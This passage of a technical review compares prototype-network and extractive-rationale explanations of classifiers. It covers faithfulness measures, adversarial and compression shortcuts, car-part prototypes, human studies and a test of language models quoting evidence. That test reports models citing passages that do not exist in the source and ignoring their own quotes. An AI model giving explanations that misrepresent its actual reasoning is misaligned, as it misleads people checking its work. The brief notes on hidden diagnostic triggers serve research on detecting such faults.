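In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. TesNet compares the directions of vectors, and the Gaussian network treats each prototype as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution with its own width. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its maximum, so a prototype that matches the whole background equally well scores low. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee a label.

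| Network | Birds | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 99 | 199 |
| Gaussian network | 95 | 63 | 257 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |
| TesNet | 58 | about 16 | 295 |
| PIP-Net (better of two methods) | 18 | 30 | 103 |

PIP-Net's lists are short because its weights are sparse and non-negative. Listing the few prototypes with a weight for the predicted class gives that class's exact score, so the program only has to bound the scores of the other classes. This is easier than in ProtoPNet because when one prototype matches strongly at a position, the others can match only weakly there.

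The number of prototypes needed varies widely around these averages. For PIP-Net on birds, the standard deviation was 38, about twice the mean of 18, so some photographs must have needed far more prototypes than the average. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on birds here but 239 in the 2025 experiments, although both networks were about 84% accurate. The length of a guarantee therefore seems to depend on a network's training as well as its design. For TesNet and the Gaussian network on birds, the geometric methods did not finish in the time allowed.

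### Keeping the rationale and deleting it

When the exclusion guarantee holds, the claim that the output came from the selected text alone is true by construction, but it may explain very little.

In one ERASER task, for example, a classifier receives a factual claim and a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design on this task without showing it which passages people had marked as evidence. It predicted the labels with an F1 of 0.718, but the agreement between its rationales and the marked evidence was 0.000, so the passages it selected were not the reason a person would give. It may have learned to guess from the wording of the claim. With training on the marked passages, agreement rose to 0.234 and the F1 for labels barely changed, at 0.719.

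ERASER's retention and deletion measures are more informative for methods that give every word an importance score but let the model read the whole text. To calculate them, DeYoung and colleagues keep or remove the most important 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the changes in the model's confidence. They also score a random ordering of the words, a baseline needed to interpret the results. Higher scores are better for comprehensiveness (deletion), and lower scores are better for sufficiency (retention). On the fact-checking task, attention scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness and 0.122 for sufficiency, hardly better than the random ordering's 0.034 and 0.122. LIME scored 0.212 and 0.014.

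The two measures also test different claims. Suppose a classifier gives the review "Not disappointing in any way, an excellent film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table compares two one-word rationales, using invented probabilities.

| Rationale | Word alone | Text without the word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Not" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

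"Excellent" is the better rationale by sufficiency because it was enough for the prediction, although the classifier could have done without it. "Not" is the better one by comprehensiveness because the prediction needed it, although it was not enough by itself. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, neither measure is correct in general, because "faithful" does not specify what claim an explanation is supposed to express. They describe any such test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

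Seen this way, the guarantees for penguins and birds are a very strict test of sufficiency. ERASER compares a text with a few altered versions and averages the changes, whereas Soria and colleagues consider every set of similarities that fits the explanation and use the worst one. A typical rationale from a post-hoc method would probably fail such a strict test, so the long prototype lists are not evidence that prototypes explain less than highlighted words do.

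Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine these choices. Their example is American consumer credit, where a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its principal reasons. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again would probably care more about deletion than retention.

Good scores on both measures don't show that the reasons are good ones. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) extracted passages from European Court of Human Rights cases to explain a classifier's predictions of whether the court would find a violation. The passages scored well for faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave.

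### Texts unlike any in training

Both measures depend on how a model responds to a text with parts removed, which may be unlike anything it trained on. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) repeats this objection to measuring sufficiency, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why it matters.

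If a model's confidence drops after someone removes a word, removing the word caused the drop. The problem is that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder that stands for a hidden word and subtracts the new probability from the old one. The placeholder never appeared in training on this task, so the data did not determine how the model would respond to it. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the placeholder 0.90, the importance of "superb" is 0.05, but if it gives the placeholder 0.10, the importance is 0.85. The difference comes from accidents such as the model's random starting weights.

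Their solution is to train the model on incomplete texts too. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random, with the original label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

The added training also changed which explanations scored best. Anchors is a post-hoc method that searches for a few words that nearly always fix the prediction. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it had a better sufficiency score than LIME with ordinary training (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better). With the added texts, LIME was better, at 27.1 against 31.0. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best method fell from 72.8 to 47.8. The added training produces a different model, so some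 of these changes may reflect real differences in what the models rely on. Even so, a ranking that reverses after such a small change in training is a weak basis for choosing a method.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a version of both measures that masks part of each word's vector instead of removing whole words. A word with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its vector in the retention test and about 20% in the deletion test. This should bring the altered texts closer to real ones, but a model is unlikely to have trained on partly erased words either.

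An extractive classifier partly avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because its predictor trains on the selector's excerpts. The text left after a rationale is deleted is still unfamiliar, so a low score on a deletion test remains hard to interpret. Training on excerpts also lets the predictor learn any hidden signals in the selector's choices.

### When a language model quotes its evidence

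A large language model can give a label and quote the passages that supposedly support it. These quotations may look just like an extractive rationale, but the model has read the whole document, so text it didn't quote can also affect the label. This is true even if the model writes the quotations first so that they can influence the label.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested how much such quotations matter to a model's prediction. Two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, predicted from the protocols (registered plans) of 250 clinical trials whether each trial would be completed or end early. For each protocol, they gave a probability and quoted up to five passages word for word as evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages, asked for a new prediction, and compared the change with the effect of deleting a similar number of random passages of similar length.

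Deleting the quoted passages changed DeepSeek's probability 1.4 times as much as deleting random ones, and GPT's 1.2 times as much. For 37% of the protocols, DeepSeek gave exactly the same probability after all the passages it had quoted were deleted. Between 16% and 19% of the models' quotations could not be found in the protocols, an error that is impossible for a selector that copies words from its input.

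DeepSeek used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5%, so some of its unchanged answers could hide small changes. On a second task, estimating how many people a trial would enrol, deleting the quoted passages had 1.8 to 1.9 times the effect of deleting random ones. The quotations therefore tend to point to text that matters, but they don't support the claim that this text alone produced the output. A developer could make that claim true by having a second model predict from the quotations alone, as FRESH does with its extracted passages.

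Shen's alternative is a simple classifier that detects named concepts in the internal vectors of a small language model. Each concept multiplies the odds that a trial will end early by a fixed factor, and the explanation quotes the passage where the concept was most active. On trial completion, deleting those passages had 2.6 times the effect of deleting random ones, though on enrolment the classifier did no better than the language models. The classifier's arithmetic is exact, but the passages it quotes are less reliable as explanations. In one case, it attached the concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" to the passage "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

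The same case shows how much a list of the largest terms can leave out. The five concepts listed had factors of 1.25, 1.25, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, which multiply to 0.55 and so favour completion. But the classifier predicted, with a probability of 52%, that the trial would end early, because 30 smaller concepts had a combined factor of 1.92. Shen's explanation includes that combined factor, so a reader can see that the smaller concepts changed the prediction. A prototype display could do the same with two extra numbers. For penguin A, it would show 80 points from the royal beak, 35 from everything else and 47 for the runner-up. This would account for the photograph's whole score, though it wouldn't guarantee the label for other photographs.

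### Evidence that is missing

Sometimes a label depends on what a document doesn't say. The original version of ERASER's fact-checking dataset has a third label, "not enough information", for claims that a document neither supports nor refutes. DeYoung and colleagues left these claims out of ERASER. A rationale for that label would have to be a passage, and no passage can show that the rest of the document doesn't mention the claim's subject.

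An extractive classifier could still learn the label through a hidden signal, using an irrelevant sentence to mean "nothing found", and the reader would learn nothing from that sentence.

A prototype network accounts for absent features better, because low similarities are part of its calculation. Photograph A gets the label "royal penguin" partly because nothing in it looks much like an emperor's beak. The usual display shows only the best matches, so readers don't see this directly. But the two-prototype list for A implies it, because no unlisted prototype can have a similarity above the neck patch's 3.

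### A property of the whole image

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a picture is symmetrical. No small region is enough to decide this, so an accurate rationale would have to include nearly the whole picture. It would be true that the output was computed from the selected pixels, but the same is true of any classifier that uses its whole input.

A network with whole-image prototypes, such as the digit network, could match the picture with another symmetrical one, but the reader would have to guess that both pictures are symmetrical and that this is what they share. Part-prototypes are less suitable, because each one keeps only its best match and discards the location. If the patches don't overlap much, a face and the same face with its features rearranged could get similar scores.

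What is called a part-prototype can also represent a whole image. Soria and colleagues' networks for the CIFAR photographs ended in a grid with a single position, so every "patch" was the whole picture, and a box around the match would have surrounded all of it.

### Colour or shape

A rationale consisting of a pelican's beak doesn't show whether the beak's colour or its shape mattered. Text rationales have this problem less, since "orange" and "long" are separate words that a selector can choose between. A matching patch from a past case is often ambiguous in the same way. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, point out that a prototype of a white pelican could stand for a white neck, an orange beak or the beak's shape.

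Their method alters one visual property of a photograph at a time and measures how far its similarity to the prototype falls:

importance = similarity before the change − similarity after it

The program shifts the colours to test hue, warps the image with a wave to test shape, and smooths away fine detail to test texture. It also tests contrast and saturation. The location of the patch stays fixed, so the comparison is always with the same part of the bird. For the pelican, hue and shape were important. Another prototype, from a spotted catbird, matched a patch of a very different colour. The network had responded mainly to the dotted pattern and hardly at all to hue, though a person might have expected the prototype to stand for "green".

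This is a post-hoc explanation of a built-in one, and the earlier objection applies again, because a purple or wavy bird is also unlike the training photographs. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the distinction into the network. One branch receives the photograph in greyscale. The other receives a colour version only 28 pixels across and processes each pixel separately, so it can respond to colour but not to shape. At each position, the network multiplies the similarity scores from the two branches. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the combined score is 0.18, and a reader can see that the colour was the poor match.

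The grey branch works like an exclusion guarantee for hue, because its input contains no hue. The input does contain brightness, which depends partly on colour, so the branch can still tell a yellow bird from a dark blue one. Shape and texture are also still combined in a single number.

### A mislabelled past case

Namazov and colleagues found serious labelling errors in existing datasets of human rights cases. In one dataset, 3,549 training cases were labelled "no violation", but only 652 were cases in which the court had found none. Most of the others had failed the court's admissibility requirements, so it never decided whether there was a violation. In some of the rest, the court did find a violation, but the written conclusion lacked the keywords that the labelling program looked for.

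If a prototype classifier trained on these data drew its "no violation" prototypes at random from the cases with that label, about four in five would be mislabelled. A lawyer who saw that the system had compared a new application with an inadmissible one could object to that comparison and ask for the prototype to be removed. An extractive classifier trained on the same data would show only passages from the new application. Those passages might look odd, but they would not reveal that earlier cases were mislabelled.

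This advantage has limits. A mislabelled case that doesn't become a prototype still affects training but never appears in an explanation. Removing a prototype also doesn't undo what the encoder learned from the false labels. And the lawyer needs the complete past case, since an extract may not show whether the case was admissible.

### An input unlike any training example

If a classifier trained only on birds receives a photograph of a car, the selector will still pick something, perhaps a wheel, and the predictor will still divide its probability among bird species. It will still be true that the output came from the wheel alone. A rationale does not indicate whether the image belongs to any of the classes the classifier was trained on, although in this case a reader could tell from the wheel that it does not.

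In a prototype network, an unfamiliar input should be far from every prototype, which can serve as a warning. This works only if the display includes the similarities themselves, because the probabilities may not reveal them, as in the digit network. It also depends on the encoder, which was not trained on cars and could place a headlight close to a bird's eye.

Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of a guarantee as another sign of trouble. Guarantees were longer for wrong predictions than for correct ones (141 prototypes against 12 for car models, for example), which makes length a plausible measure of uncertainty. But all the photographs came from the usual test sets, so the results don't show that an unfamiliar kind of image would also need a long guarantee.

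The table sets the two styles side by side on these five cases.

| Hard case | Extractive rationale | Prototype list |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Has no passage to show | Low similarities affect the score, but the usual display omits them |
| Property of the whole image | Must include almost everything | Whole-image prototypes can match it; part-prototypes may lose it |
| Colour or shape | Shows the region only | Adds a patch to compare, which narrows the options |
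| Mislabelled past case | Never shows it | Shows it if it became a prototype |
| Unfamiliar input | Gives no general warning | Low similarities can give a warning, if displayed |

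## When the model's similarity is not ours

A birdwatcher can check whether two beaks look alike by comparing the pictures, but ProtoPNet measures the distance between two vectors. The birdwatcher has to trust that close vectors correspond to similar-looking beaks. If they don't, the birdwatcher can't use a high similarity score as a reason for a label or rely on a low one as a warning.

### What the display takes for granted

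In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues argue against assuming that a network's measure of similarity matches a person's. ProtoPNet justifies a label by placing a patch of the new photograph beside a patch of a training photograph. This explains the label only if the viewer finds the patches alike in the respects that led the network to match them. Otherwise the viewer would have to interpret the latent vectors, which come from an opaque network. The explanation therefore requires that two patches be similar to ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a person.

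ProtoPNet's training doesn't require the model's similarity scores to match human judgments of similarity. The classification error and the cluster and separation costs favor vectors that distinguish the species, so the model can use any feature that does this, including one that people can't see.

Requiring the model's similarity to match ours is a demanding standard, since even two experts don't always agree about which birds look alike. The explanations would still have some value if the model and people disagreed in a few cases. It matters more whether those disagreements occur on the photographs a classifier is likely to receive, and whether the display would reveal them.

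### A head on the stomach

To test the first half, Hoffmann and colleagues looked for patches that the network scores as similar but people don't see as similar. They trained ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species, took a correctly labelled photograph, and chose a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a bird's head matched to a head. They then adjusted the photograph's pixels in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's similarity score somewhere else, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. They changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for people to notice.

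In one published example, the head prototype then matched the stomach with a higher score than the head had received before. The label stayed correct, so the output gave no sign of trouble. To measure how often this works, the researchers took 200 correctly labelled photographs and tried to move each of the five best matches to some other position. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs when ResNet-18 supplied the early layers, and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. The rate for a single match would be lower.

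Hoffmann and colleagues don't find this result very surprising, because neural networks in general are vulnerable to crafted noise. The experiment proves that the model's similarity can differ from ours, but it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, since no camera would produce such noise by accident.

### Compression as a clue

The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint artefacts. In a real collection, some classes could be more compressed than others if their photographs came from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their photographs to 20% quality. They trained the network on the mixture, then compared its response to compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph.

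To a person, the compressed and uncompressed versions match a prototype about equally well. But in the published examples, the prototype that best matched the compressed version scored far lower on the uncompressed one, where other prototypes ranked highest. Accuracy also fell sharply.

| Early layers | Same 100 species compressed, as in training | No photographs compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
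| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had evidently learned to rule out half of the species by compression. This would also explain why the scores in the first column are higher than the 76% to 80% that the same designs reached on ordinary photographs. If ResNet-18's accuracy stayed at about 80% on the species without compression, it must have fallen to roughly 9% on the other half.

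An explanation from one of these networks would show a bird's head beside a similar head, and a viewer would take the markings on the head as the reason for the score. This result is more worrying than the stomach experiment because nobody has to tamper with a photograph. The same problem could plausibly arise in medicine, where two hospitals may use different scanners and treat different patients.

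Unfamiliar images can cause a similar problem. PIP-Net is supposed to flag them by giving them low scores, and this worked when a network trained on pets was tested on photographs of cars. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) could not reproduce this success with PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, which on average accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

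### Birds explained with car parts

In their main experiment, Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT, whose prototypes are patches of real training photographs, on the 200 bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the closest patch in latent space that they could find in a collection of car photographs, and fine-tuned the model. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that were not among the 200. The table shows accuracy on the original birds, averaged over five runs.

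| Transformer supplying the vectors | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The smallest model lost 6.7 points, but the best one lost only 1.5. For the best model, car parts worked as well as parts of other birds. In one explanation, a model identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matched a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

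A prototype can be part of the computation without being a relevant case. Nobody would accept a headlight as a reason for calling a bird an auklet, yet this explanation is structurally as good as any other from ProtoViT. The prototype is the vector of a real patch, the similarity enters the score, and moving the prototype would change the score.

Prototypes work like a surveyor's landmarks. A surveyor can fix the position of a house by its distances from a church, a mill and a bridge, but three petrol stations would do just as well. What a prototype looks like to a person need not matter either. 2,000 prototypes supply 2,000 measurements of each photograph, and the final weights can learn to identify the species from these if the prototypes are varied enough. Where the prototypes lie does make some difference. When Baniecki and Biecek skipped the search for close patches and used car photographs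 for projection during training, accuracy was only 68.6% to 77.1%.

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that ProtoViT's original bird prototypes are good reasons for its classifications. This doesn't prove that the prototypes are misleading, and many of them do resemble the parts they match. But a viewer's impression is weak evidence too, because people tend to find a likeness when they are looking for one. When the prototypes were of cars, black wings matched black car doors and a black head matched a dark window. Someone who saw only the small patches might have found these matches convincing.

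### The highlighted patch and the patch that counted

Even when two patches look alike, the box may be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet draws the box by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and enclosing the highest values. But each similarity can also depend on pixels outside the box, such as the grass behind the sparrow's beak.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this problem spatial misalignment. They define it as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that can be caused by altering only pixels outside the highlighted area. An explanation is aligned if such alterations can't change the map. To estimate misalignment, they take the best-matching prototype in each test photograph and use a program to search for the changes outside its box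 that lower its similarity most.

They applied this to four designs trained on bird images. ProtoTree, the only one not yet described in this report, replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree in which each branch depends on how well one prototype matches the image. The box shift in the table is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

| Design | Fall in similarity | Box shift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
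|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its similarity although nothing inside the box had changed. TesNet did much better, and it stayed robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training terms. They think this is probably because TesNet compares vectors by direction instead of distance. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because pixels outside one prototype's box may be good evidence for another prototype. As with the stomach experiment, the program searches for the worst case, so ordinary changes of background should usually have smaller effects.

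Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the highlighting by deleting the highlighted pixels. If the highlighting is right, the similarity should drop quickly. They removed up to 2% of each photograph, most important pixels first, and averaged the remaining similarity over the whole process. With ProtoTree's own highlighting on uncropped bird photographs, the prototypes kept 98% of their similarity. With prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), a method that traces the score back through the network's layers to the pixels, they kept about 77%. The difference was smaller for a ProtoPNet trained on cropped birds, which kept 39% with its own highlighting and 31% with PRP, probably because almost any box will fall on the bird when it fills the picture.

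A misplaced box can also make a sound model look biased. ProtoTree's own highlighting made 35.4% of its prototypes and 51.9% of the matched patches in test photographs appear to lie almost entirely on the background. PRP placed only 0.5% of each there, including just one prototype. Someone who relied on the original boxes might have needlessly removed about a third of the prototypes.

PRP is itself a post-hoc method, so a part-prototype explanation is only partly built in. Its similarity score is built in and exact, but people mostly look at the post-hoc claim about which pixels the score came from.

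### Does the objection need an attacker?

Some of these failures require access that an outsider usually lacks. Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker who can reach the model and all its data, and the noise in the stomach experiment depends on the network's own weights. Defenders of prototype networks can use this to answer the security worry, but not the objection about meaning, because other failures occurred without an attacker. The compression shortcut arose in ordinary training, ProtoTree's standard display put the boxes on the background, and PIP-Net treated birds as familiar X-rays. Besides, the developer always has full access, and an explanation is often meant to let other people check the developer's work.

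A better reply is that a hospital or regulator could inspect a prototype network's fixed list of reference cases before anyone uses the model, though this would catch only some faults. An audit would expose the car parts at once if it included the whole photographs behind the patches. PIP-Net isn't open to this kind of substitution because it has no projection step. But the prototypes in the compression experiment were real birds of the right species, and an auditor would have approved them. The fault lay in how the network compared them with new photographs, which a list of cases doesn't show. Baniecki and Biecek also found that PIP-Nets for medical images can carry a hidden trigger that changes the diagnosis while the explanation looks plausible, and that inspecting the prototypes doesn't readily expose it.

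The final weights, rather than any likeness between birds and cars, may also account for part of the car result. The substitution introduces errors, and retuning the weights helps to correct them. Baniecki and Biecek say that the two influences still need to be separated. If the weights account for most of the result, the experiment is poor evidence that ProtoViT represents birds and cars similarly. But the prototype pictures would then be a poor guide to why the model chose a label, because the reason would lie mainly in the weights, as it did for the digit prototype that looked like a 2 but counted more towards a 7.

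### Training the network to ignore what people ignore

One remedy is to include the troublesome changes in training, which for crafted noise means training on photographs with such noise added. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, this reduced the share of photographs with a moved match from 99.5% to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% for ResNet-34. But accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34, which few users would accept.

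Dealing with compression lowers accuracy much less. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed half of the training photographs at random, regardless of species, compression no longer predicted the species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was between 76.3% and 77.7%, close to that of an ordinary ProtoPNet, and at most 1.7 points lower when the photographs of half the species were compressed. The similarities also became more stable, though not completely stable. This method works only for disturbances that someone has anticipated.

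Sacha and colleagues tried two changes to reduce misalignment. The first, random masking, covers a few rectangles of a training photograph with grey or noise. The second runs each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The table shows how much ProtoPNet's best match weakened, with these changes in place, when the program altered pixels outside the box.

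| Training | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 28.4% |
| Random masking | 5.0% | 28.3% |
| Penalty | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Both | 1.7% | 1.3% |

With both changes, accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed within 0.1 points of the original on both datasets. The penalty makes training about 40% slower. This is the most convincing remedy, although it did little for ProtoPool, whose loss fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%. It also doesn't guarantee exclusion, because pixels outside the box can still affect the score. A well-placed box also doesn't ensure that the network compares its contents as a person would.

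### Naming the property that matched

Nauta and colleagues' test of one visual property at a time and LucidPPN's separate colour score, both described earlier, address that last problem. Either could show a birdwatcher that a match depended on colour.

Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that Nauta and colleagues' test alters the whole photograph, so its results don't depend on where the box is. This is useful when boxes are unreliable, but it also means that a fall in similarity after a change of hue could come from the grass as well as the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that some matches remain unintelligible even with the help of this test. Both methods are also limited to the properties their designers chose, and neither was designed to show that a match depended on JPEG artefacts.

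### Letting people correct the prototypes

A person who notices a bad prototype could also correct it. Barnett and colleagues did this for mammograms using a radiologist's marks on individual images, which take expert time to make. ProtoPDebug, by Andrea Bontempelli, Stefano Teso and colleagues, needs less work. It shows people where a prototype responds on a small number of images and uses their feedback to steer the network away from unwanted features such as backgrounds.

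*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) addresses prototypes that mix two concepts, such as a bird's head and its wing. Its method, YoursProtoP, builds on PIP-Net. It first finds prototypes whose strongest matches fall into two distinct groups of vectors. A person then labels the matching patches as concept A, concept B or something else. The program copies the prototype with its final weights and trains one copy to respond to each concept, leaving the rest of the network almost unchanged. The two copies replace the old prototype in the calculation, so the correction changes the model as well as the explanation it displays.

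Michalski and colleagues automatically split the ten most mixed prototypes on the bird dataset, which raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. They also recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets, to judge whether prototypes were consistent. Participants judged 91.7% of the selected prototypes inconsistent for birds, 86.1% for cars and 70.6% for pets. After the split, they rated 80% to 88% of the new prototypes as more consistent.

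The people who gave these ratings had just specified the splits, and there was no comparison with an arbitrary split, so the ratings may be too favourable. On pictures of pets, two people agreed on how to label a patch only about half the time, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts. Splitting may also reduce accuracy, which declined on artificial pictures of birds as the number of splits grew.

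However, people can only correct errors they can see. Splitting a prototype into "head" and "wing" makes its matches easier to name, but if the network recognises heads partly by compression artefacts, the patches and the labels people give them will still look fine.

### How three designs compared in 2025

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, by Philipp Schlinge and colleagues, applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all built on ResNet-50. The table gives two results for birds. A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the photograph.

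| Design | Accuracy | Active prototypes per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 68 |

PIP-Net was also the most stable when Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed a photograph's colours, brightness and sharpness and added noise and mild JPEG compression. This is to be expected, since PIP-Net learns its prototypes by matching altered versions of the same picture. The result supports the general idea of training a network to ignore changes that people ignore.

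The prototypes still didn't correspond well to parts that people would name. Agreement between a prototype and a single body part was low for all three designs, and only slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype often seemed to represent different things in different photographs. ProtoPNet's automatic removal of background prototypes discarded about 108 of 2,000 but hardly changed how much of the highlighted area lay on the background.

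Better highlighting only partly solved the problem. Schlinge and colleagues tested PRP, which Xu-Darme and colleagues had recommended, by adding noise outside the region it highlighted. The highlighting was most reliable for PIP-Net and least reliable for ProtoPool. PRP seems to work best when a network already separates different parts in its latent space, so it is least reliable for the networks whose prototypes are hardest to interpret.

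Schlinge and colleagues changed the original training procedures to make the comparison uniform, and accuracy on birds and cars was roughly 5 to 10 points lower than in the original papers. PIP-Net had a 7 × 7 grid instead of its usual 28 × 28, which probably made its parts less precise. The setup may therefore partly explain the low agreement with body parts. But agreement was still far from perfect in Carretero and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which included newer designs.

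## What people can do with selected parts and with similar cases

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "least auklet" and shows a birdwatcher an explanation. A researcher could measure whether the birdwatcher likes the explanation, can predict the label from it, notices when the label is wrong, or identifies more birds correctly with its help.

Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. People can like a display without learning anything from it. If ten matching prototypes are all named "least auklet", anyone can predict the classifier's label, but they can't tell from the names whether that label is right. Someone who notices an error may still not know the correct species. People may also make better decisions by accepting every label from an accurate classifier, without noticing any of its errors.

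An explanation can also improve people's understanding without making them more confident. In an experiment from *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 25 people saw prototypes that explained a simulated driving program, and another 25 saw no explanation. Half of the 20 scenarios contained unfamiliar roads and obstacles that made the program fail. The prototypes helped people anticipate these failures but did not raise their overall confidence.

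### Ten clinicians and a ProtoPNet

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse with a built-in explanation. They adapted ProtoPNet to estimate a foetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar made 65 estimates in each of three stages, at least a day apart. Participants saw only the image in the first stage, the image and the model's estimate in the second, and the matching prototypes and heat maps as well in the third.

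| What the clinicians saw | Average error | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| Image and estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The model's estimates clearly helped. The further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations could easily be chance. Practice may also have contributed to that improvement and to the rise in confidence, because the explanations always came last. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

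The effect varied widely between clinicians. With the explanations, one clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. A third, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the estimates. An explanation can therefore do harm by leading people to ignore a good prediction. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand predicted who would improve. Trust in the model did not rise significantly.

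Nicolson and colleagues made the explanations more complete than usual by removing small weights until four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average. But the task was unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging gestational age by eye. Ten participants are also too few to detect a modest benefit.

Researchers in this field rarely test their explanations in any way. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Of these, 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful.

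### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. They compared four kinds of explanation on the 200 bird species. GradCAM, a post-hoc method, uses gradients to draw a heat map over the photograph. BagNet has a built-in heat map, because it scores small regions separately and adds up the scores. The other two were the built-in explanations of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

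In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species, with the names hidden, and tried to pick the correct species. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right species when the model was right | Picked the right species when the model was wrong |
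|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and the size of this difference shows how well they could notice errors. It was about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet, but only 5 for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree.

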